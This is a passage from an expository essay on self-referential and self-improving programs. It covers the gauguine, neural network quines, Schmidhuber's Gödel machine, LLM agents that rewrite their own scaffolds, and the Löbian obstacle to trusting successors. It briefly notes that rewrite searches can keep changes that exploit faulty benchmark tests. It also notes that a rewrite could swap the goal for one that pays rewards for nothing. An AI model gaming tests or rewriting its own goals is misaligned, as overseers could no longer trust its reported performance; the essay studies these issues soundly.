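The gauguine's guesses leave out much of what the program needs to run. Its code calls the grammar by name, and so does a correct guess, but the guess doesn't include the grammar's definition. The quine in the first section also depended on an interpreter, but it reproduced everything its programmer had written. The gauguine reproduces only what remains after the programmer has supplied the grammar and the language.

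Chandra and colleagues defend building in the grammar with an argument they credit to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. To learn the grammar, the program would need a grammar of grammars, which it would have to learn from something else in turn, so the programmer has to build something in at some level. They also point out that they didn't tailor the grammar to the gauguine. The grammar covers Church programs that perform inference over Church programs, and the gauguine's prior probability among them is minuscule.

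Fodor's argument shows that the program needs some starting point, but not that the starting point can be this close to the answer. Every candidate is a function that takes a list of guesses and returns an inferred distribution over guessers. The grammar also has ready-made parts for running a guess on a history and for splitting a history into its earlier stages. So the programmer has specified what kind of program the gauguine is, and the gauguine has to infer which program of that kind it is.

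A broader grammar would require little extra evidence. If the gauguine's prior $w$ fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits on the mixture's extra loss would rise only from about 20 bits to about 40. But the computation would become unmanageable, because there could be a million times as many candidates to run, and many might never halt. Chandra and colleagues put off learning the grammar for this reason.

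### From guessing to acting

The gauguine has no goal, no reward and no surroundings that its guesses could change, so it never has to use a prediction of its own behaviour to decide what to do. Wentworth's machine ran into trouble when it had to do this, and universal agents that learn to predict their own actions face the same problem.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies similar inference to agents in a world, but it infers the programs of other agents rather than an agent's own. Given a record of an agent's actions, a language model proposes programs that might be controlling it. The method gives the action each candidate program predicts a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ among the alternatives, so that one mistake doesn't eliminate the candidate. It then reweights the candidates by Bayes' rule and runs the most likely ones to predict the agent's next action.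 In principle, an agent could apply this method to a record of its own actions.

The language model also helps with the search. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* similarly replaces an exact calculation over infinitely many programs with a weighted sample of programs from a language model. Faster software is another option. In *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce memo, a language that runs nested inferences of this sort efficiently on modern hardware. But approximate search creates a problem for a gauguine that doesn't arise when the target is another agent. The search is part of what produces the gauguine's guesses, so a correct candidate would also have to predict the search's errors. If no candidate does, the grain-of-truth condition no longer holds.

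The gauguine has drawn little published response. *Ganguine*, a stub on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, changes the spelling and leaves out the inference. It defines a "ganguine" as an object that tends to produce copies of itself at random.

### Neural networks that output their own weights

Earlier work tried to train neural networks to describe themselves. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, set out to build a network that outputs its own weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A network can't easily output all its weights at once. If its last layer has 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that layer has 1,000 weights, but the network outputs only 10 numbers at a time. Their network therefore takes the position of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value, so a full copy takes one query per weight.

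The input layer has the same problem, since connecting 20,100 possible positions to 100 units takes about two million weights. Chang and Lipson filled this layer with fixed random numbers and left it out of the self-description. As with the gauguine's grammar, the part supplied from outside is larger than the part the system describes.

Training aimed to reduce the loss, which was the sum of the squared differences between the network's 20,100 adjustable weights and its predictions of them. This target is awkward because every adjustment changes the numbers the network has to predict. The best ordinary training method reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10. Alternating ordinary training with "regeneration", which replaces the weights with the network's own predictions of them, reduced it to 0.86 after ten rounds, an average error of 0.0065 per weight. Regeneration alone quickly drove all the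 weights towards zero. A network whose weights are all zero can only output zero, which correctly predicts every weight.

Chang and Lipson then trained a network to classify handwritten digits as well. It got 90.41 per cent right, against 96.33 per cent for an identical network that only classified digits. As training went on, the network, which had to do both jobs with the same weights, became better at digits and worse at describing itself. A quine in Python doesn't face this trade-off, since it can contain any other code and still print itself exactly.

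The copies also deteriorated, and after some generations they could no longer do the additional task, according to Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025). In 2021 Randazzo and colleagues trained networks to produce nearly the same offspring even from slightly damaged weights, partly by copying some of the weights exactly. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that it is hard to call a network that outputs only its weights truly self-replicating, and instead trains networks to contain the information needed to rebuild the mechanism that produced them. Pedersen and colleagues gave up exact copying. Each of their networks copies itself, generates random changes to the copy and controls how large the changes are. The networks also generate controllers for simple tasks such as balancing a pole, and those whose controllers do best become parents.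 When the experimenters reversed the pole-balancing controls, the population recovered within a few generations.

Language models are much larger, and a model normally can't read its own weights while it runs. *Dalek* (2026) mentions one proposed substitute, an approximate self-model kept outside the network. On his website, Chandra lists the related question of how to train the type of network used in language models to generate a copy of its own weights, perhaps a lossy one.

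Hintze avoided copying the weights by returning to von Neumann's method. A small language model outputs a genome of 1,791 bytes, which is a program that builds and trains a new model. The genome's text is also the new model's training data, so the new model learns to output it too. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because almost any change to such a compact program breaks it. When Hintze added comments, which the program never executes, some errors became harmless and later generations inherited them. Selection could then improve the models, but neither these models nor those of Pedersen and colleagues determine whether a change is an improvement before making it.

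## The Gödel machine and the self-rewriting programs named after it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It is the best-known complete design for a program that reasons about its own code. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that mean "this formula cannot be proved".

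The machine runs once, for $T$ steps, on a computer. Its state $s$ is a string of bits that holds everything in memory: the software $p$, the inputs and outputs, and any work in progress. At the start, $p$ has two parts that share the processor. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a program, called `switchprog`, and a proof that running it would be better than continuing to run $p$. If it finds both, the machine runs `switchprog`, which can overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

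One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots in partly unknown surroundings. Its reward is proportional to how long it lasts, up to 100 years. The robot's first solver might make it wander at random, and a useful rewrite might make it turn back while it can still reach a known depot.

### The axioms, including those about the machine itself

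The searcher can prove things about the machine because the programmer supplies six groups of axioms:

1. Hardware: how each instruction changes the state. For example, the instruction pointer goes up by one unless there is a jump.
2. Rewards and costs: what each instruction and output costs, and which inputs count as reward. For example, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
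3. Environment: whatever the programmer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs.
4. Uncertainty and strings: probability theory, statistics, arithmetic and rules for handling strings of bits.
5. Initial state: the exact bits in memory at step 1, which include the software.
6. Utility: the goal, as a formula.

The fifth group is the self-description. Schmidhuber avoids circularity here with a quine, much as Wentworth does. When a proof needs the axiom that gives the initial value of bits 7 to 9, for example, a short routine can generate it.

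The machine can also read its running state, which a quine can't supply. An instruction called `state2theorem` reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the current proof, with a time label. In Schmidhuber's example, the searcher calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, and it produces the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The 5,555 steps in between are spent checking that the bits are readable and reading the clock. Some bits are not readable because running the reading routine changes them, as it does the instruction pointer. The machine can sometimes deduce such values from the code instead.

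Apart from reading the memory in this way, the searcher can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. It has no instruction for inserting an invalid step, so a finished proof doesn't need to be verified separately.

### The target theorem

In the standard version, the utility of a state is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

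$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over how the environment reacts. The machine has one bit, `switchbit`, that is normally 0. Setting it to 1 starts `switchprog`. The searcher must prove, for some particular time $t_1$ in the near future, that

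$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that this bit has this value". The time label gives the machine enough time to detect that it has a proof and act on it. If $t_1$ has already passed by then, the machine doesn't switch.

The right-hand side includes the possibility of a better rewrite later, because the searcher continues its work if `switchbit` stays at 0. Suppose the robot's present solver would earn 40 units of reward, a rewrite would raise this to 100, and the searcher has an even chance of soon finding another rewrite worth 180. Waiting is then worth $0.5\times180+0.5\times40=110$, which is more than 100, so the target theorem is false and the machine should wait.

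Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem extends this to any utility function that can be written as a formula. If the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short. The machine can either switch now or keep searching, and the option to keep searching already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. The utility of switching also includes what happens afterward, so it would be lower if the rewrite damaged the machine's ability to make good rewrites in future. The machine therefore doesn't need a second program to supervise its self-improvement and a third to supervise the second.

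"Globally optimal" is a strong phrase for this result, since the comparison covers only what the initial searcher would have gone on to do. It leaves out even a much better rewrite if the searcher would never have found a proof for it. The argument also requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent. If the robot has a false axiom that a depot refills every night, it may prove that it should adopt a route that leaves it stranded.

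The Gödel machine's target theorem compares two hypothetical states that differ in `switchbit`, rather than predicting which value the bit will have. Although the machine is reasoning about its own decision, this comparison largely avoids the trick that kept Wentworth's machine from ever answering. But the Gödel machine still has to reason about what its searcher, or the searcher of a rewritten version, would prove later, and that reasoning runs into the obstacle from Löb's theorem that Fallenstein and Soares describe.

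### Finding a proof

The searcher tries short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, instead of listing all proofs in order of length. Each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$, giving each one $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. If it needs 100 steps to produce its proof, it succeeds in phase 10. Each phase takes at most $2^i$ steps, apart from the time needed to undo failed attempts, so all ten phases together take at most 2,046 steps.

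In general the search takes about $1/P(w)$ times as long as the best technique would alone. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Schmidhuber can call the searcher optimal up to a constant, but the constant can be enormous. If there are two kinds of instruction, a technique of 100 instructions has a probability of $2^{-100}$, and the searcher doesn't reach it before phase 100. That phase could take $10^{30}$ steps, which at a billion steps a second would last longer than the age of the universe.

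Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also rewrite its proof searcher. To justify this, it often only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is probably worth the moment it takes to install the new code, whatever the exact reward. This reply is reasonable, but the original searcher still has to find the first of these proofs.

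Some proofs may be short even when the starting solver is sophisticated. Schmidhuber considers starting with AIXI($t,l$), Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI. Before acting, AIXI($t,l$) searches every proof up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. At each step afterwards, it runs up to $2^l$ of these programs and follows the one with the highest self-assigned rating. AIXI($t,l$) cannot skip the long preparation because its proof search is fixed. If pressing a lever always brought reward, a Gödel machine that started with AIXI($t,l$) could prove that it should stop preparing and start pressing.

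The machine may also change its axioms or its utility function, provided the change is better by the standards of the old one. It might spend ten years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. In a world where the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, it might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software.

For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem has a proof, so the machine runs its first solver forever. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this and remarks that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". That is true only if people need proofs to make improvements. Programmers routinely improve software by making a change and running tests, and they rarely prove that the change will help.

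### Where the probabilities are

The Gödel machine uses probability to describe its environment. The distribution $\mu$ in the utility formula is an unknown member of a set $M$, which the environment axioms define. $M$ could contain every computable distribution, as in a Solomonoff-type mixture, or only those in which the current input reveals the whole state of the world. Schmidhuber's example of a resulting theorem is that whenever certain bits have certain values, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998. The solver can be a Bayesian learner, and a proof can show that an experiment is worth carrying out.

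Unlike the gauguine, which weighs many candidate programs, the Gödel machine does no Bayesian learning about itself. It has only one candidate, the bits in its initial-state axioms, and accepts it with certainty. If a programmer copied one of those bits wrongly, the machine couldn't correct the mistake by becoming less confident in it. It might use `state2theorem` to observe a value that contradicts the axioms. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for a useless rewrite.

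Schmidhuber describes a version for unreliable hardware, in which the axioms give each instruction a probability of working correctly and theorems hold only with some probability. He notes that a failed prediction doesn't produce a contradiction if its probability was below one. This version represents uncertainty about what the hardware will do next, but it still treats the machine's initial program as certain.

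The machine also lacks a way to express logical uncertainty. Suppose a new sorting routine was faster in all of 10,000 trials, but the searcher has no proof that it is faster in general. A Bayesian might give that claim a high probability and install the routine. The Gödel machine can install it only if its axioms let it turn the trials into a theorem about expected utility. Otherwise it treats the routine like one that had never been tested.

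### Attempts to build one

The first attempt to build the machine came from Schmidhuber's laboratory. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) says that the original definition needed repairs before anyone could program it. The definition adds up reward over future time steps without specifying how the machine should represent them, and its target theorem includes `switchbit` but not the program that the bit starts.

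Their solution uses continuations, a standard device in some programming languages. A call stack records how a running program reached its current point, and a continuation describes what it still has to do. If $\bar{s}$ is the machine's present state, the utility of running continuation $c$ from some state $s$ is

$$u_{\bar s}(s,c)=E_{\mu_s,M_s}\big[\,r_{\bar s}(s,env)+E_{\kappa_c,K_c}[\,u_{\bar s}\mid env\,]\,\big].$$

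The first term is the reward in state $s$. The second is the utility of whatever comes next: $K_c$ is the set of possible next states and continuations, and $\kappa_c$ gives their probabilities. For an ordinary instruction with only one possible result, the formula reduces to the reward now plus the utility of the next state. The revised target theorem compares two continuations:

$$u_{\bar s}(s,\{\text{wait until }t;\ \text{switchprog}\}) > u_{\bar s}(s,\{\text{scheduler}\}),$$

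where the scheduler is the routine that divides time between the solver and the searcher.

The bar over the first $s$ means that the utility function comes from the machine's present state, even when the machine is evaluating a rewritten version of itself. If it came from the rewritten state, `switchprog` could replace the goal with one that gives enormous rewards for nothing, and the rewrite would pass because it would be judged by that new goal. The model of the environment does come from the state being evaluated, since the machine will normally learn more as it runs.

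The machines in this family differ in how they find the proof. A machine can generate theorems until one matches the target, as in the original design. Alternatively, it can start with a candidate `switchprog`, copy its own state into a sandbox and run both continuations there until the inequality is settled or time runs out. Running both to the end would be impractical, because simulating them at full speed takes twice as long as living through one, so two thirds of the machine's remaining life would be over before it could act on the result. A useful evaluation therefore needs a shortcut, which again requires proof.

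Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote a virtual machine and a programming language for it, but reported no experiments and called the full machine an "ongoing effort". They estimated that adding a proof searcher to an existing program would do little harm. The searcher might take half the processing time, but a computer twice as fast would compensate for that. They also warned that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine to converge on a poor program.

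Their 2012 follow-up was *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, and the implementation was still incomplete a year later, when Steunebrink described the project in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight was the part that worked. It is a system in which a running program can inspect and change its variables, its pending function calls and its code. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks and lets the program interrupt itself between any two of them, which gave it about 50 million opportunities a second on a desktop computer of the time. Inspecting a process stops it by default, but a program can also let it continue and watch it change.

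Steunebrink thought the problem of inspecting running code was solved. The team was still working on how to describe Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight was running, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are normally built to reason about something that doesn't change, while a Gödel machine's prover reasons about a running program that includes the prover itself. A process in Sleight can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine, so the virtual machine is a layer that the program doesn't rewrite. In this respect, Sleight falls short of the original ideal.

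### Keeping the rewrites and dropping the proof

The idea of rewriting a program and keeping the changes that turn out well predates the Gödel machine. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which lets a learner modify the way it learns. From time to time, the algorithm checks the learner's reward history and undoes modifications that weren't followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful, because measuring past success doesn't show that a modification is the best available.

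The recent systems with "Gödel" in their names have gone back to judging changes by tests instead of proofs. Each is an agent made up of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that holds its instructions, provides its tools and controls when it runs. The language model writes changes to the scaffold.

Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own running program. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent reads its current algorithm, measures its performance, has the language model write new code, and calls its improvement routine again. It installs the code by monkey patching, which means replacing functions in memory while the program runs. The agent can also patch the improvement routine itself. In this respect it is close to Schmidhuber's design, but it bases changes only on measured performance and the language model's judgement.

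The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own entire Python codebase, so the agent making the improvements is also the one being improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real faults in open-source software and automated tests check the result.

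Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each with its own version of the scaffold. The system picks an agent from the archive, lets it modify its own code, and tests the new version on coding problems. Because the archive preserves earlier versions, the search can follow several lines at once and return to one it had left, whereas a Gödel machine has only its current software. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The model was the same throughout, so the gain must come from changes to the scaffold, apart from any luck in picking the highest scorer from many candidates.

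An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. A version with better editing tools might solve no more problems today but produce much better versions later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates an agent by the performance of its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is called clade-level metaproductivity. The Gödel machine's target theorem also takes account of the later rewrites that a rewrite makes possible, which a simple test of each version does not. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of clade-level metaproductivity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The search has to estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far, so the theorem doesn't give it a Gödel machine's guarantee.

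The Huxley-Gödel Machine reportedly solved 34 of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 56.7 per cent. With so few problems, chance alone could easily move the result by six points. One of its agents, transferred to the language model GPT-5, scored 57.0 per cent on the related SWE-bench Lite, about the same as the best hand-designed agents.

### Bayesian choice among agents

A search can use Bayesian methods to treat a clade's record as limited evidence about its future. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* summarises a method by Lai and colleagues (2026) that gives each clade a probability distribution over its success rate and chooses between clades by Thompson sampling. The search draws one random value from each distribution and extends the agent with the highest draw.

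Suppose one clade has solved six problems out of ten and another has solved one out of two. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives expected rates of 0.58 and 0.50. Thompson sampling picks the second clade about 38 per cent of the time, because two problems are little evidence of how good it is, whereas a search that always picked the higher expected rate would ignore it. As evidence builds up, Thompson sampling picks clades that are probably worse less often.

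This self-rewriting system does contain Bayesian beliefs, but they are about success rates. The hypotheses are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each clade, and they don't describe what an agent's code does or why it succeeds. The beliefs belong to the search procedure that chooses among the agents, and an agent doesn't need to hold any of them to edit itself.

### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The flawed tests are the same before and after a program rewrites itself, so a rise from 17 to 53 per cent still suggests real improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry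 over to other work, because a search that keeps whatever passes will also keep changes that happen to suit the faults in the tests.

Comparisons between systems are weaker still. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that Liu and colleagues (2026) report 78.3 per cent on a 60-problem set with the same name as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. They used a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the 13-problem difference between the two systems could come from the model, the search or both.

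Some newer systems use different criteria for accepting a rewrite. AIDE² keeps one only if it passes a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for the search to exploit the visible tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores edits before running them. Like the Gödel machine, it judges a change in advance, though a score can be wrong in ways that a valid proof from true axioms can't. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys it along with the systems above. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), also named after the Gödel machine, describes a method for coding agents that it calls comparative evolution.

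### What is left of the self-reference

These agents get their self-description by reading their own files, which the definition of a quine rules out as cheating. This is no drawback for an engineer, because the description is accurate and changes whenever the code does. But it covers only the scaffold, not the language model that reads the files and writes the edits. That model is a fixed set of numbers that the agent uses without reading them.

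*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as state that can change, and the calls to the language model, the code repositories and the test results as outside resources. As long as those resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the entire history of rewrites. Self-modification can therefore make the agent faster or more reliable, but unless the environment supplies new information, it can't let the agent solve a problem that no program with the same resources could solve. The same limit applies to Schmidhuber's machine, whose proof searcher is also part of the state.

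The Darwin Gödel Machine still has a real feedback loop. If an agent improves the tools with which it edits code, its next edit to itself may be better, and that edit may improve the tools again. A fixed optimiser working on someone else's program has no such loop. However, the loop can't change how the language model selects promising edits. In a Gödel machine the corresponding part is the proof searcher, which the machine can describe completely, reason about and replace. An agent with a frozen model can only change how it calls the model, for instance by requesting several proposals and testing each one. When the Huxley-Gödel Machine was moved to GPT-5, the experimenters rather than the agent replaced the model, which does most of the reasoning, and the scaffold still worked with the new one.

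The agent therefore still has access to its own source code, but not much of a self-model. Nothing in the scaffold predicts what the agent will do, and any expectation about the effect of an edit exists only implicitly in the language model. Instead, the system tests each new version by running it to see what happens. That works for coding problems, where a failed version wastes some computer time and the search can return to that version's parent. It works poorly when the agent has only one life, which is the case Schmidhuber designed his machine for, because testing a policy for a whole lifetime would use up that lifetime.

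*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to connect the two approaches. It starts from a self-improving program built on Kleene's recursion theorem, replaces its evaluator and its rule for making changes, and adds a set of axioms and a utility function as read-only data. The paper claims that the result is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits the global optimality theorem. If so, it also inherits the theorem's assumption that the machine's axioms are consistent, which a machine of this kind can't prove if they are.

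## A proof-based agent that must trust its own successor

An agent that can't prove its own axioms consistent can still prove a great deal about practical matters such as petrol and fuel depots, but it has difficulty when it considers building another agent that reasons from the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They study agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward formalisation of such an agent runs into the obstacle immediately.

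### What the parent would have to prove

Suppose an agent runs the heating in a greenhouse, and its goal $G$ is that the greenhouse never freezes. The agent reasons in a theory $T$, which contains arithmetic and a description of the greenhouse. It takes an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b\to G$, that is, that the greenhouse never freezes if the agent does $b$. If the action is opening a hot-water valve, the proof might be a temperature calculation.

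Now the agent considers handing the controls to a successor that has a faster processor but uses the same rule and the same theory. The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will do $b$ only if $T$ proves $b\to G$. With $\Box_T\varphi$ as shorthand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the parent knows, for every action $b$ open to the successor, that

$$b \to \Box_T(b\to G).$$

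To approve the handover, it needs $b\to G$. The missing step is

$$\Box_T(b\to G)\to(b\to G),$$

which means that if $T$ proves the action safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it already proves safe outright.

The parent could therefore approve the successor by working out everything it might do and proving each action safe in advance. But the parent wanted a faster successor to make decisions that the parent has no time to work out itself.

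A mathematician who believes that $T$ is true can see that the successor is as safe as its parent, but the parent can't use the belief that $T$ is true as a step in a proof.

### Ever weaker successors

The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and define a ladder of theories:

$$PA(0)=PA,\qquad PA(n+1)=PA(n)+\text{“if }PA(n)\text{ proves }C\text{, then }C\text{”, for every formula }C.$$

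An agent that reasons in $PA(7)$ has the missing step, so it can approve a successor that reasons in $PA(6)$. That successor can approve one that reasons in $PA(5)$, and so on. After seven handovers, the agent in charge reasons in $PA(0)$ and can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA. People who work on the problem compare this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides.

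Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the sequence. An agent could use $PA(\omega)$, which combines all the theories $PA(n)$, and could then approve a successor at any finite level. But it has to choose a particular level, and each later successor must use a lower one. Logicians can extend the hierarchy beyond $PA(\omega)$ with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. So the line of successors always ends, and until it does, each agent accepts a weaker theory than the agent that built it.

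### Professor Quirrell's game

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already given a talk on open problems in which the first was how an AI can replace itself with a better one that believes as much mathematics as the original. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Benja Fallenstein (2012) turned this problem into a game against Professor Quirrell, a Harry Potter character.

The player starts with a score of one. In each round, Quirrell shows a computer program, and there are three possible moves. Taking the winnings ends the game and pays out the score. Self-destructing loses everything. Doubling down doubles the score and starts another round. From then on, the program Quirrell showed in the previous round chooses each move instead of the player, in response to a new program.

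Quirrell will bring about self-destruction if he can. The player should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that apply this same rule to any program they accept. The game leaves out the comparison of expected values that a real agent would make before rewriting itself, so the only question is whether a rewrite is safe.

Fallenstein's program `AI(n)` searches an enormous but finite number of theorems of $PA(n)$. If one of them states that the offered program is safe, `AI(n)` doubles down, and otherwise it takes the winnings. If Quirrell offers `AI(6)` to `AI(7)`, then `AI(5)` to `AI(6)`, and so on down to `AI(0)`, the score doubles seven times and reaches 128. If he offers `AI(7)` a copy of itself, `AI(7)` takes the winnings. Because the search is finite, a proof in PA could in principle settle whether the copy is safe by simulating the whole search, but that proof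 would be far too long for the search to find.

A quine avoids this problem easily. A program that contains its own text can double down whenever Quirrell offers that exact text and take the winnings otherwise. The program is clearly safe, and it can keep doubling for as long as Quirrell keeps offering that text. But it would also reject a copy of itself with one variable renamed, so it can't improve.

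Fallenstein's own candidate keeps the descending levels but doesn't fix the agent's starting level. Its theory, $PA_K$, extends PA with a symbol $K$ for an unspecified whole number and the principle "if $PA(K)$ proves $C$, then $C$" for formulas that don't mention $K$. The program `AI_K` doubles down on $p$ if $PA_K$ proves that $p$ is safe for $K$ steps. Because $K$ is unspecified, the proof also works with 5 or 5 million in its place, so $p$ is safe for any number of steps. When `AI_K` examines a copy of itself, it tries to prove that the copy accepts only programs that are safe for $K-1$ steps. The copy adds one step, so it is safe for $K$ steps. Every generation can therefore run the same code, even though the levels still descend.

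The commenter vi21maobk9vp found a gap in the proof, which used the expression $K-1$ where the argument allowed only a definite number. Fallenstein soon posted a second attempt. The idea held up, and Yudkowsky later said he was surprised and impressed that it also worked for agents that treat building a successor as an ordinary action. However, $PA_K$ is weak in one respect, since among formulas that don't mention $K$, it proves only what $PA(1)$ does.

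### A quine that accepts stronger successors

In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, proposed a program called `AI_Q2`. It comes in versions numbered by $n$, and in outline it does this:

```
AI_Q2(n), when offered program p:
1  go through the first n^^^n theorems of PA(n)
2  look for a theorem that, whatever program q Quirrell offers p,
3      p does not self-destruct, and
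4      if p doubles down on q, so does AI_Q2(m) for some m
5  if there is one, double down
6  otherwise, take the winnings
```

Line 1 sets the theory and the length of the search. The arrows stand for an operation that makes numbers grow very quickly, so a version with a higher $n$ uses a stronger theory and searches much further. Line 2 makes the theorem cover every program that Quirrell might offer next, without listing them. Line 3 rules out immediate disaster. It is easy to check for most programs, because a program that contains no instruction to self-destruct passes.

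Line 4 mentions `AI_Q2`, so the program needs its own text to write down the theorem it is looking for, and the recursion theorem supplies that text. The successor only has to be at least as careful as some version of `AI_Q2`, not safe in any absolute sense.

This is enough to keep the game safe. Suppose a version of `AI_Q2` doubles down on $p_1$, and the theorem it found is true. Then $p_1$ doesn't self-destruct in the next round. If $p_1$ doubles down on $p_2$, some version of `AI_Q2` would have done so too, after proving that $p_2$ meets the same two conditions. So $p_2$ doesn't self-destruct either, and the same argument applies to each later round. The argument assumes that every $PA(m)$ is true, which an outside observer can assume and `AI_Q2` never has to prove.

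Dai explained that his method relies on relative consistency instead of consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but it can often prove that if it is consistent, then some other theory is too. `AI_Q2` makes a similar comparison. When `AI_Q2(3)` is offered `AI_Q2(4)`, it has to prove that if `AI_Q2(4)` accepts something, then some `AI_Q2(m)` accepts it too. Taking $m=4$ turns this into "if `AI_Q2(4)` doubles down, then `AI_Q2(4)` doubles down". So `AI_Q2(3)` accepts a successor that believes more mathematics than it does, which no `AI(n)` can do.

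One commenter noticed that Löb's theorem can even help, by leading `AI_Q2` to accept the simple quine, which doubles down only on itself. Let $F$ be the theorem that `AI_Q2` needs about the quine. Since the quine never self-destructs and accepts only one program, $F$ is true as long as some version of `AI_Q2` accepts the quine. If PA proves $F$, a version with a large enough $n$ will find the proof and accept. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if $F$ is provable, then $F$" and therefore, by Löb's theorem, proves $F$.

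Dai also claimed that `AI_Q2` could accept a successor that ran the same algorithm with a different theory $T$ that the parent's program doesn't mention, as long as the parent could show that a certain formula, if provable in $T$, was also provable in the parent's own theory. He acknowledged the mistake after another commenter pointed out that the parent and successor have different formulas, because each formula contains a description of its own program.

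His argument fails as stated, but the reasoning used for the simple quine can repair it in some cases. Suppose PA proves that every theorem of $T$ is also a theorem of some particular $PA(k)$. Let $S$ be the claim that whatever the $T$-program accepts, some version of `AI_Q2` accepts. If $S$ is provable, a version of `AI_Q2` with a high enough number can combine $S$ with any proof on which the $T$-program acts to get the proof it needs for its own decision. So if $S$ is provable, it is true, and $S$ is again provable by Löb's theorem. The repair doesn't cover a theory that proves more than every $PA(k)$, such as standard set theory.

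A commenter asked why the program needed the numbered theories when it could use one trustworthy theory from the start. Dai agreed that the numbered theories perhaps gave only "an illusion of self-improvement", because no version of `AI_Q2` gets beyond $PA(\omega)$.

### What the game leaves out

Yudkowsky objected that quining approaches treat "modify self" and "do something in the environment" as different kinds of decision. In Quirrell's game they are different, since accepting a program is a special move with its own test. But a greenhouse agent could also make a successor by ordering transistors and assembling a second computer that runs the agent's code. Each step would be an ordinary action, which the agent would have to justify by proving that it leads to $G$, so the Löbian obstacle would return. The agent would trust a copy of itself installed on its own processor but not the same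 copy on the second computer.

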